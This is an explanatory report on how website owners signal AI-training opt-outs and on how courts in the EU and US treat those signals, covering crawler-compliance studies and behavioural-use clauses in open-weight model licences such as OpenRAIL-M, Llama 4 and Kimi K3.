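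Cloudflare also tries to turn the signals into a contract. Its standard text makes complying with them a condition of access to the site and declares any restriction a reservation of rights under EU copyright law. However, the text sits in comments, which crawlers skip, so they don't process the terms they are supposed to accept. More than 3.8 million domains already used Cloudflare's managed robots.txt to refuse AI training, and Cloudflare announced that it would add `search=yes, ai-train=no` to their files. It left out `ai-input` because it did not know what those customers wanted.

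RSL 1.0 (Really Simple Licensing) lets a site link from robots.txt to a machine-readable licence file. The licence can permit or prohibit uses such as search, AI training and AI input, vary the terms by type of user or by country, and ask for credit or payment, for instance per crawl or per use in training. An owner can therefore offer permission for a fee, which neither Content Signals nor AIPREF can express. The offer has no effect unless the developer's software looks for it and someone agrees to pay.

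A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium developed the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, which follows EU copyright law closely. Its core is a value of 1 or 0 that indicates whether the owner reserves the right to text and data mining. A site can publish the value in a file, a header or a tag on the page, and publishers can embed it in e-books and PDFs. The value does not distinguish AI training from other mining. To offer terms, an owner can add a link to a policy in ODRL, the rights language that Salas and colleagues' checker reads.

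For photographers, a statement inside the image file may be more useful, because it travels with copies. IPTC's photo metadata standard has a data mining field whose fixed values include prohibitions on all data mining, on AI training, on generative AI training alone, and on everything except search indexing. C2PA, a standard for signed records of where a media file came from, has also had an entry for training and data mining, with separate answers for each use. A signature lets a program detect changes to the record but not its removal, and websites often strip metadata from uploaded images.

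| Format | Where the statement sits | What the owner can state |
|---|---|---|
| AIPREF drafts | Header or robots.txt | Yes or no to generative AI training and to search |
| Content Signals | robots.txt | Yes or no to search, AI input and any AI training |
| RSL 1.0 | Licence file linked from the site | Permitted and prohibited uses, kinds of user, price or credit |
| TDMRep | Site file, header, page tag, e-book or PDF | Whether the owner reserves all text and data mining, with a link to terms |
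| IPTC photo metadata | Inside the image | One choice from a list of graded prohibitions |
| C2PA | Signed record attached to the file | A separate answer for each kind of mining, training or inference |

The labels are easy to confuse. Cloudflare writes a refusal as ai-train=no, and the IETF group writes it as train-ai=n. If a site owner pasted Cloudflare's wording into a Content-Usage line, an AIPREF program would not recognize the label and would return "unknown".

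*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026) distinguishes five properties that people conflate when they call a statement machine-readable: software can find it, parse it, interpret it, act on it and verify it. Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, whose public archive of web pages many developers train on. An IPTC field in a photo is easy to interpret, but a crawler that never opens the file's metadata won't find it. None of the formats lets outsiders verify that a developer kept a page out of training.

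### The shared token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a short draft to the IETF, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it, and Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had already started building support. A site writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but with a fixed token in place of a crawler's name:

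```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This example from the draft, quoted in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), disallows AI training on the whole site except the press kit. The AIPREF vocabulary defines training, and the paths work as they do for any crawler.

The opt-out uses the User-Agent line because every robots.txt parser can already process a group for a crawler name it does not recognise. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains that Google's parser discards lines it does not recognise, so it would discard a Content-Usage line until Google updated the parser. A company can find out whether it may train on a page by using its existing software to check whether a crawler called `__usage_ai-training` may fetch that page.

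The asterisk group never applies to the token. A museum that blocks all crawlers from its whole site has therefore not stated a preference about training, and would have to add a group for the token to do so. This matters if a developer gets the museum's pages from someone else.

Of the four companies, only Microsoft has given an exact start date:

- **Microsoft** will honour the token from 1 February 2027 as it crawls pages, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. Sites that rely on its older NoArchive and NoCache tags have until 1 March to set new preferences if they want to keep their restrictions. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, gives 1 February as the date when the old tags end, which seems to confuse the two deadlines.
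- **Google** aims to support it "in 2027", in the announcement that Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes. Google's crawler documentation narrows this to early 2027, according to Rijo.
- **OpenAI** aims to implement it "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls, according to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.
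- **Anthropic** has given no date.

The token will not mean quite the same thing everywhere. If a site refuses training, Google plans to treat it as also refusing Google-Extended, unless the site has separate rules for Google-Extended. That would also keep the site out of grounding in the Gemini app, which the AIPREF definition of training does not cover. Allowing Google-Extended would not help a museum that wants Gemini to cite its pages but not train on them, because it would permit both.

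### Objections to the token

Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out, as Abu-Fadel reports. The AIPREF vocabulary is formally neutral, because it treats the absence of a stated preference as "unknown". But Springer is right about the effect, because a developer that wants data is likely to treat "unknown" as a yes wherever the law allows it. The burden of opting out falls most heavily on people who run small sites and have never heard of robots.txt. Reversing the default would shift the burden to developers, who would need explicit permission from millions of sites, many of them unmaintained. Whether developers should have to do that is a question of copyright law that a file format cannot settle.

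Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that sells advertising for independent publishers, calls the token "window dressing". The four companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using archives such as Common Crawl. If a scraper copies the museum's site and sells the text, the buyer's own crawler never reads the museum's robots.txt. Scraped pages usually come with their web addresses, so before training, the companies could fetch the current robots.txt for each address and drop the pages it opts out. This would miss copies on other sites, but it would cover much of the purchased data and apply the token to use, as its design intends, rather than only to the companies' own crawling.

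The token also does not cover live retrieval. A chatbot that reads a news article each time someone asks about it can replace a visit to the newspaper without training on the article. Microsoft is adding a separate preference for grounding, and warns publishers that using it may make them less visible in AI products. Google's control for AI answers in search is a switch in its webmaster tools. Google began testing the switch with a few British site owners in 2026, according to Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results*. A publisher that wants to stay out of both training and AI answers will therefore need the shared token, Google's switch, Microsoft's preference and whatever controls the other chatbot companies offer.

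Cooper also finds the omission of search notable, since Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market. The IETF group already had a provisional definition of search, and the two companies could have offered sites a simple way to allow search but refuse training. Instead, the token covers only training, the less contested of the two.

Critics say the companies should have waited, but supporters reasonably point out that crawlers already in use can read the token without the new parser that the similar Content-Usage line would need. A site owner can also write one group instead of keeping up with a growing list of crawler names. Even Bannister considers the token worth having as one more control. However, companies whose crawlers can read the token are not obliged to obey it, and Meta has not promised to support it.

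Springer calls the joint announcement "the antithesis" of the standards process. Kelley's draft is an individual submission, one of more than a thousand that the IETF receives each year, and the working group has not adopted it. But the companies have told site owners to expect their crawlers to support it within months. If enough owners add the group to their files, the working group will find it hard to choose a different design, even if its members prefer one.

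## Whether crawlers must obey opt-outs, and whether they do

An opt-out signal has no legal force of its own, but European Union law gives it some. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. Article 4(3) withdraws this permission if the rightsholder has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Developers may therefore mine a museum's web pages without asking unless the museum has properly opted out, in which case they need its permission. A separate exception in Article 3 covers scientific research by universities, museums and similar organisations, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

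### The AI Act and the missing list

Under copyright law alone, an owner has to discover the copying and sue. The EU's AI Act adds oversight by a regulator. Article 53(1)(c) requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, which includes finding and respecting Article 4(3) opt-outs. A recital to the Act extends this requirement to models trained outside the EU.

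A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. According to *Copyright & AI*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology-industry policy site, signatories promise to follow robots.txt. They also promise to follow other protocols that a standards body has adopted, or that are state of the art, widely used and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but the Act still binds it.

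The European Commission set out to list generally agreed opt-out protocols. It consulted on seven candidates and found strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, a summary by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. The first workshop, in June 2026, went badly enough that the Commission delayed the second, and there is still no agreed list. For now, robots.txt is the only protocol the Code names.

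The Disruptive Competition Project objects most to two candidates, TDMRep and a system that attaches opt-outs to individual files through C2PA records. It argues that anyone can alter a file's metadata, that websites routinely strip it, and that a record of how an image was made doesn't establish who owns the copyright. It also notes that a site could reserve all mining through TDMRep while allowing GPTBot in robots.txt, giving crawlers contradictory instructions. These are real problems, but robots.txt, the industry's preferred solution, doesn't help photographers whose pictures appear on other people's sites. Metadata also goes missing largely because platforms remove it, which they could stop doing.

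### How courts read "machine-readable"

Courts have had to decide without a list what counts as a machine-readable opt-out. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares the national rulings. Its author, Paul Keller, co-edits the IETF's vocabulary of preferences.

In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided a dispute between the publisher DPG Media and HowardsHome that was not about AI training. It held that the directive doesn't prescribe one technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, in a case that also wasn't about AI training, was far more lenient and accepted that a ban on scraping or data mining in a website's ordinary published policy could be an "appropriate" reservation. On that reading, almost any sentence on a public web page that states such a ban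 would be enough.

The fullest treatment comes from a Hamburg case against LAION, a non-profit association that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion links to online images, each with a text description. According to a court press release translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION started with an American dataset of image addresses and captions. Its software downloaded each image and kept the address and caption if the caption matched the image. The finished dataset does not contain the images themselves. In the second half of 2021, the software downloaded a preview of a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, and he sued.

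Under the agency's terms, which Technology's Legal Edge reproduces, visitors were not allowed to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site for any purpose, including downloading, indexing, scraping and caching. The same wording appeared in the site's source code, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

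Hamburg's regional court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because it regarded LAION's work as scientific research. The court added that the agency's clause would probably have been a valid opt-out, since language models can process ordinary sentences. On 10 December 2025 the higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal but disagreed about the clause. It held that software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to leave the content alone automatically, and that capturing the text is not enough. It judged this by the technology available when LAION made the copy in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that software could do it then. The clause never mentioned text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the clause covered it.

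Kneschke would have lost even with a valid opt-out in robots.txt, because the court also accepted the research exception, to which opt-outs don't apply. The opt-out ruling matters more for companies that use LAION's dataset. The dataset holds only links, so a company that wants the pictures has to download them itself, and opt-outs apply to those copies if the company relies on the general exception.

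### The same clause in 2026

A company downloading the same preview picture today could have a language model read each website's terms once, record the answer, and skip every image on the sites that refuse. A current model would easily recognise that a ban on bots that download or scrape "for any purpose" covers text and data mining, even though the clause doesn't use the term. Software can therefore interpret the clause and act on it, as the Hamburg court required. Open Future also doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion about copying in 2025.

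The Hamburg test concerns whether software can understand a reservation, but it is less clear how far a developer has to go to look for one. LAION's software worked from a list of image addresses and had no need to open the agency's terms page. The copy in the source code might help the agency, but a program that requests only the image file would miss that too.

The clause is also too broad to follow literally. It forbids indexing, but an agency that sells pictures presumably wants search engines to list them. A person would guess that the agency objects to copying and tolerates Google, and a program would have to be written to assume the same or it would remove the agency from search results. LAION argued in the appeal that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can find, understand and classify it without risk of error. That standard looks too strict, since even robots.txt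 files contain typos, but a developer should not have to guess what the owner meant.

The agency's sentence was ineffective in 2021 and is probably effective now, although nobody has edited it. No court has said when it would have taken effect. Kneschke lost partly because he had to prove what software could do when LAION copied his photo. Most photographers don't know when a developer copied their work, let alone what the best software could do at the time. Judging developers by the tools they had is fair to them, but robots.txt is still the better choice for owners who want certainty.

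The same test could give the new shared token for refusing AI training more force than its supporters have promised. Once Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have software that reads the token and excludes pages from training, it will be hard to argue that a machine cannot interpret it. Since the test depends on what technology can do, a European court might also hold Meta to the token, even though Meta hasn't agreed to support it.

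Kneschke appealed again, to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard the case on 3 September 2026 (AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*). His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption isn't data mining, because mining requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy in the legal sense and said the court would have to refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If the court refers the case, an answer on machine-readability could take much longer.

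### Whether training counts as mining

Article 4(3) gives rights holders a right to opt out of text and data mining, so it governs AI training only if training counts as such mining. The Hamburg appeal court did not need to decide this, because LAION had only compared pictures with captions.

In a November 2025 case about song lyrics that a language model had memorised, the regional court in Munich held that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made in training the model itself (LG München I, 2025). If that is right, a developer needs permission for copies made in training whether or not the owner has opted out. The case is on appeal.

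A year later Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the opposite view. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, had sued Google over Gemini, a chatbot that looks up press articles to answer questions. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. He nevertheless gave his opinion that the mining exception generally permits training. The judges don't have to follow him, and he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If they take his advice about which questions to answer, they will not decide whether the exception permits training.

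Szpunar's answer is better than no ruling for owners who have opted out, because it gives their opt-outs legal effect, but owners who haven't would do better under the Munich court's view.

Szpunar treats live answers differently. He proposes that a chatbot may infringe a press publisher's rights if it bypassed an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, to reach an article, or if its answer copies the article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Publishers have no right over the facts themselves. A robots.txt file probably doesn't count as an effective technical barrier, since a crawler can ignore it.

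Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. He singles out the assumption that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found to be true. This is a fair challenge to the whole opt-out approach, and members of the IETF group raised a similar worry about publishers that depend on search engines.

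### Fair use and robots.txt in the United States

American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). A developer that copies without permission relies on fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. If training is fair use, ignoring an opt-out doesn't infringe copyright, but if it isn't, the developer needs permission even from owners who never opted out.

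Two federal judges in California ruled on generative models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that such training would often be illegal. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. None of these rulings depended on a crawler ignoring an opt-out, so they offer website owners little guidance.

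Owners have therefore turned instead to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. His reasoning fits how the file works, because a crawler has no password or key to bypass when it fetches a page that robots.txt closes to it.

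A German court has since ruled on training in the United States, on different grounds. GEMA, a German music collecting society, sued the music generator Suno in Munich. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court spent 30 pages explaining fair use and then ruled against Suno. The court found that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno not to copy the works for training in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

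Judges have been more willing to act when a developer bypasses a barrier than when it ignores a written request, as Stein's comparison and the Suno ruling illustrate. In the United States, a site owner who wants legal help enforcing a restriction is therefore better off with a login page than with an opt-out in robots.txt.

### How many sites opt out

IPTC continuously checks the websites of about 500 news publishers for opt-outs. It includes publishers whose robots.txt blocks IPTC's own crawler, because excluding them would remove the sites most likely to opt out. Of the publishers it checks, 50.9% block none of the 63 AI and scraping crawlers on its list, and 24.2% block more than 20.

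| Opt-out | Publishers using it |
|---|---|
| robots.txt blocks CCBot (Common Crawl) | 41.3% |
| robots.txt blocks GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 38.1% |
| robots.txt blocks Google-Extended | 29.9% |
| robots.txt blocks ChatGPT-User (pages fetched for a user) | 24.8% |
| robots.txt blocks bingbot (Microsoft, search) | 1.2% |
| A site-wide TDMRep file | 9 sites |
| An RSL licence | 2 sites |

The crawler that publishers block most belongs to Common Crawl, a web archive rather than an AI company. Publishers seem to have realised that AI developers can get their pages from the archive, though blocking the crawler now doesn't remove pages from earlier archives. Almost no publishers block Bing's crawler, which fits their wish to stay in search results.

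The two bottom rows are relevant to the Commission's list because the Code asks signatories to follow additional protocols that are widely adopted. TDMRep, which the Commission is considering, is on fewer than 2% of these sites. When few publishers use a format, developers have little reason to make their crawlers read it, which in turn gives publishers little reason to adopt it. An official list could change this, which is the best argument for including a protocol that isn't yet popular.

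IPTC's figures understate refusals in one respect, because IPTC counts a crawler as blocked only if the rule applies to the site's top-level address. A museum that closes only its archive to GPTBot counts as not blocking it. The figures also don't represent the web as a whole, since news publishers are among the owners with most reason to object. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found a similar level among the world's most visited sites in September 2026, with nearly 40% closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules (*Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*). Zyte's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* adds that three in four top sites publish the file but few name individual crawlers.

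Most of this refusal is recent. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied three widely used training collections. It estimated that in about a year, robots.txt files had closed off around 5% of the text in one collection, C4, and 28% of the text from C4's most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

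The disagreement between courts affects how much of C4 had been validly withdrawn by 2024. The share is 5% if only robots.txt and similar formats count, but it may be 45% if a sentence in a website's policy is enough, as the Danish court accepted.

### What ScalePost's figure can show

In November 2026 Abu-Fadel reported that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made roughly a billion requests over 30 days, and that only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt files. This low share doesn't necessarily mean that the crawlers fail to check the rules. The count comes from ScalePost, an AI visibility firm that tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI system drafted and an editor revised, doesn't explain how ScalePost identified the crawlers.

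Under the IETF standard, a crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt instead of fetching it before every page, and should normally refresh the copy within 24 hours. If each of the four companies checked each of 50 sites once a day for 30 days, they would make 6,000 requests for the file, or 0.0006% of a billion. The reported 0.15% is 1.5 million requests, 250 times as many. Part of the difference arises because each company runs several crawlers and a publisher may have many subdomains with separate files. Still, the low percentage mostly reflects how many pages the crawlers fetch.

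The figure doesn't prove compliance either. A crawler can read the file and ignore it, and an average over four companies could combine one crawler that checks constantly with another that never does. Measuring compliance requires comparing each request with the rule that applied to that crawler and page at the time.

### Studies that compared requests with rules

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University used the university's web logs to track 130 self-identified bots over 40 days while changing the robots.txt rules in a series of experiments. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Because the researchers changed the rules themselves, they could see whether a bot's behaviour changed in response, which is stronger evidence than a count of forbidden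 requests. However, the data come from one university's sites, which may attract different bots from a newspaper's.

Commercial measurements cover more sites but offer less explanation. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, reported that 3.3% of AI bot requests violated robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt doesn't work, but that incentive alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise in six months, unless the company changed its method or its mix of customers.

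A count like this depends heavily on whether it includes pages that software fetches in response to a user's question. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports data showing that ChatGPT's page-fetching bot, ChatGPT-User, reaches sites that have disallowed it. According to OpenAI's documentation, robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a user starts them. About a quarter of the publishers in IPTC's sample have written a rule for this bot.

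OpenAI has a point, since a web browser doesn't check robots.txt when someone clicks a link. The comparison works well when a user pastes in an address and asks for a summary, but badly when the user asks a general question and ChatGPT chooses which pages to open, because the user never asked for the newspaper's article and may never see the site. A study that counts both kinds of visit together will make OpenAI look either worse or better than it should.

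Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* comes closer to what is needed because it continuously analyses traffic and robots.txt compliance on more than 5,000 websites, and treats scraping, fetching, search indexing and browsing as separate activities. It also tracks spoofing, which distorts any study that relies on the names bots give. Anyone can send requests under the name GPTBot, so such a study may attribute another scraper's misbehaviour to OpenAI. It may also fail to count a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser. Studies of self-declared bots therefore mostly cover companies willing to give their names, and probably miss the worst offenders.

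All of these measurements concern fetching, so they will become less useful as sites adopt the shared token. From February 2027, a Microsoft crawler that fetches a page whose owner has refused training may be doing what the owner wants. Only someone with access to Microsoft's training records could tell whether the company then left the page out of its training data. Website owners don't have that access, but the AI Act allows the Commission to request documents from providers of general-purpose models.

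## Behavioural-use licences for AI models

Opt-outs apply to training data. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide what to do with them, and some developers add behavioural-use clauses to the licence to rule out the uses they fear most. These clauses forbid particular activities, such as harassing people or predicting who will commit a crime.

A clause against harassment, unlike a non-commercial term, applies equally to companies and private individuals. A licence that prohibits harassment may still let businesses sell products built on the model.

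Companies that run models on their own servers forbid many of the same uses in their terms of service. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, whose policies at the time barred users from generating material for election campaigns. The wording can be almost identical to a licence's, but OpenAI receives every request and can close an account, whereas someone who has downloaded weights can run them on a computer that the developer cannot monitor.

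### The case for putting use conditions in a licence

The main argument for these clauses comes from Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, which appeared at a conference in 2022. They observed that similar model designs can find cancer in a mammogram or identify a face, depending on the training images, so a developer who shares a model can't foresee how others will use it. Companies had published ethical guidelines, but nobody could enforce them. Legislators could pass binding rules, as San Francisco did on facial recognition, but only after long deliberation, whereas a developer can attach a licence on the day of release.

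The EU's AI Act has since closed part of this gap by banning some uses, including most live face recognition by police in public places. The argument still applies in countries without such laws. BigCode, a research project that released the code-writing model StarCoder under a behavioural-use licence, notes that its contractual restrictions are the same whatever the local law.

Contractor and colleagues also warned that vague clauses are probably unenforceable. Their example was the licence for JSON, a common data format, which says "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Most people can convince themselves that they aren't doing evil, so they recommended that licensors use clear language and "objectively verifiable criteria".

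Their sample clauses show how hard that is. One forbids helping to distribute "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", which a judge might find little easier to apply than "evil". Another, for a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States, forbids forecasts for any other region because the model forecasts badly elsewhere. A program could check that restriction from the coordinates of each forecast. Most of the clauses that later became common resemble the one about propaganda.

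### Inside an OpenRAIL-M licence

The RAIL initiative, a volunteer group that promotes these licences, reserves the name "Responsible AI Licence" for licences that restrict use and require anyone who passes the work on to keep the restrictions. "Open" in the name means the work is free and recipients may relicense it on other terms if they keep the restrictions. A letter at the end shows what the restrictions cover, with M for models, D for data, A for applications and S for source code.

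BigScience (2022), the collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, wrote a general OpenRAIL-M licence that any developer can adopt. If the hospital in the earlier example published its eye-scan model under this licence, a start-up that downloaded the weights would receive a permanent, worldwide, free licence to copy, modify and distribute the model, and could charge for a product based on it.

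An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses, starting with any use that breaks the law. Several concern deception, such as spreading verifiably false information to harm others or impersonating people without their consent. Others cover discrimination, harassment, exploiting children, fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and generating information for law enforcement or immigration decisions.

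The twelfth item is "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation." A model that sorts eye scans into diabetic and healthy interprets medical results, so the licence would forbid the main use of the hospital's model. The clause makes sense for a general language model like BLOOM, which nobody had tested for medical use, but a standard list can prohibit the intended use of a specialised model.

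The pass-on clause requires the start-up to include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in any agreement under which it shares the model. Offering the model as an online service counts as sharing it. The clause also covers derivatives, which BigScience defines to include a new model trained to imitate the old one's outputs. Such a model may contain none of the hospital's weights, so software comparing the two files might find no connection.

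BigCode's later version lets a company reword the restrictions if the new wording achieves the same purpose. This is convenient for a company that already has similar terms in its customer contracts, but a program can no longer search for the original text to confirm that the restrictions are still there.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell finds the pass-on duty in the BigScience licence weaker than it looks. On his reading, the start-up has to make the restrictions enforceable but is not clearly obliged to enforce them. It is also unclear who else could enforce them. If a customer of the start-up used the model to harass someone, the victim and the hospital might or might not be able to sue. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence would require developers to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and would let the people harmed enforce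 them too. Whether courts would uphold any of these clauses is a separate question.

BigScience also reserves the right to restrict use of the model remotely. BigCode reserves a similar right but explains that the model itself has no mechanism for remote restriction. A company that hosts the model can revoke a customer's access key, but the hospital couldn't switch off a copy on the start-up's own machine.

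### Llama and the newer open-weight licences

Meta divides the terms for its Llama 4 models between two documents. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* grants the permissions and requires users to follow a separate online policy, which it incorporates by reference. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids, among other things, generating fake reviews and failing to tell users about known dangers of an AI system.

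The Llama terms also include conditions unrelated to harmful behaviour. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out has to ask Meta for a separate licence. Another condition restricts access rather than use. People who live in the EU, and companies based there, get no rights to the models that process images as well as text, although they may use other companies' products that contain them.

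Several other developers have dropped their lists of forbidden uses or never had one. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek put behavioural-use clauses on its V3 model but released R1 under the open-source MIT licence, which has none. The image generator Stable Diffusion went from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back again. The researchers think developers are struggling with the uncertainty created by clauses that are not yet standardised or tested in court.

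Competition is another likely reason. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that the Llama licence was becoming a liability for Meta, because developers now had strong alternatives and its terms could be enough to put them off. By July, he considered the best open-weight models to be Chinese, and most of those had ordinary open-source licences.

The conditions that companies still add increasingly concern money. The licence for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, requires users to obey the law but lists no forbidden uses. A business that offers customers direct access to the model needs a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026) points out that Moonshot's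 licence a year earlier had only the display condition. The French company Mistral's free licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, excludes any company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

| Model | Specific forbidden uses | Conditions based on size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Yes, in a separate policy | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | None | Separate agreement for large hosting businesses; name display for large products |
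| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | None | No free licence above $20 million in monthly revenue |
| DeepSeek R1 | None | None |
| Qwen, mid-2025 models (Alibaba) | None | None |

The conditions in the last column are much easier to check than a ban on disinformation. A company's accounts show its revenue, and anyone who opens the product can see whether it displays the name. These conditions protect the developer's income but do nothing for people harassed with the model.

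### What a licence tag tells software

Most open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Each model page can carry a licence tag that programs can read. If the tag names a common licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, a program can look up the standard terms.

The tag is much less useful for a custom licence. Amazon (2026) describes Ergo, a model it released on 1 December, as fully open-weights. The tag on Amazon's page for Ergo reads `amazon-ergo-open-weight-license`, and the tag on Moonshot AI's page for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the successor to Kimi K3, reads `kimi-k3.1-pro`. Each tag gives the licence's name but not its terms, so a program checking whether either licence forbids surveillance has to open the document and interpret the prose.

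Software can misread even a tag from a known licence family. According to the RAIL initiative's list of licences, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the version written for image generators such as Stable Diffusion, omits BigScience's requirement to disclose that content is machine-generated and its ban on impersonating people without their consent, for which BigScience's example is deepfakes. The licence keeps the harassment clause, but a program that assumed every OpenRAIL-M licence had the same terms would wrongly conclude that this one bans all non-consensual deepfakes.

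The *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* entry in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB gives a unique identifier, the category "Proprietary Free" and the full text, but none of its fields lists the 13 forbidden uses. The catalogue's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* entry, which covers the licence for Kimi K2, has the category "Permissive". A large company that automatically approved every licence in that category could miss its duty to display the model's name.

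Creative Commons avoids this problem by publishing its licences' terms as code. A similar code for AI licences would need a label for each behavioural-use clause. Alternatively, a current language model can read a licence and list what it forbids. Deciding whether someone has broken a clause is much harder than reading it.

### Four clauses and the facts they depend on

The table lists four restrictions from the licences McDuff and colleagues examined, along with the information software would need to apply them.

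| Forbidden use | Facts that software would need | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating on legally protected grounds | Each decision, the characteristics of the people affected, and any legitimate reason for a difference | The user has the decisions; sometimes only the people affected know their characteristics |
| Live face recognition in public places for law enforcement | Whether the video is live, where the camera is, who receives the matches and why | The police and the camera's operator |
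| Giving medical advice | The questions and answers, and sometimes whether a doctor supervises | Whoever runs the model |
| Weaponry or warfare | What product contains the model and how armed forces use it | Armed forces and their suppliers, often in secret |

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 500 men and 500 women for a job, and invites 100 of the men and 60 of the women to an interview. Software can calculate that 20% of the men and 12% of the women were invited. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold that US regulators use as a rough warning sign. The difference might still have a lawful explanation, such as a licence or qualification that the job requires. BigScience's clause covers uses that have the effect of discriminating, so nobody has to prove that the employer intended to discriminate, but somebody still has to obtain the employer's records,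 which the model's developer doesn't have.

The face recognition clause has more parts that a computer could check, such as whether the video is live and where the camera is. But the same model could process the same video from a railway station to find a suspect or to greet members of a travel club, and only the first use is for law enforcement.

Medical advice is the easiest of the four to detect because it appears in the model's answers. A company that hosts a model could run a second program to flag conversations about symptoms and treatment. The program would make mistakes, for example with a novelist who wants a realistic scene in a doctor's surgery, but it would have the text it needs. When a patient runs the model on a laptop, only the patient has that text.

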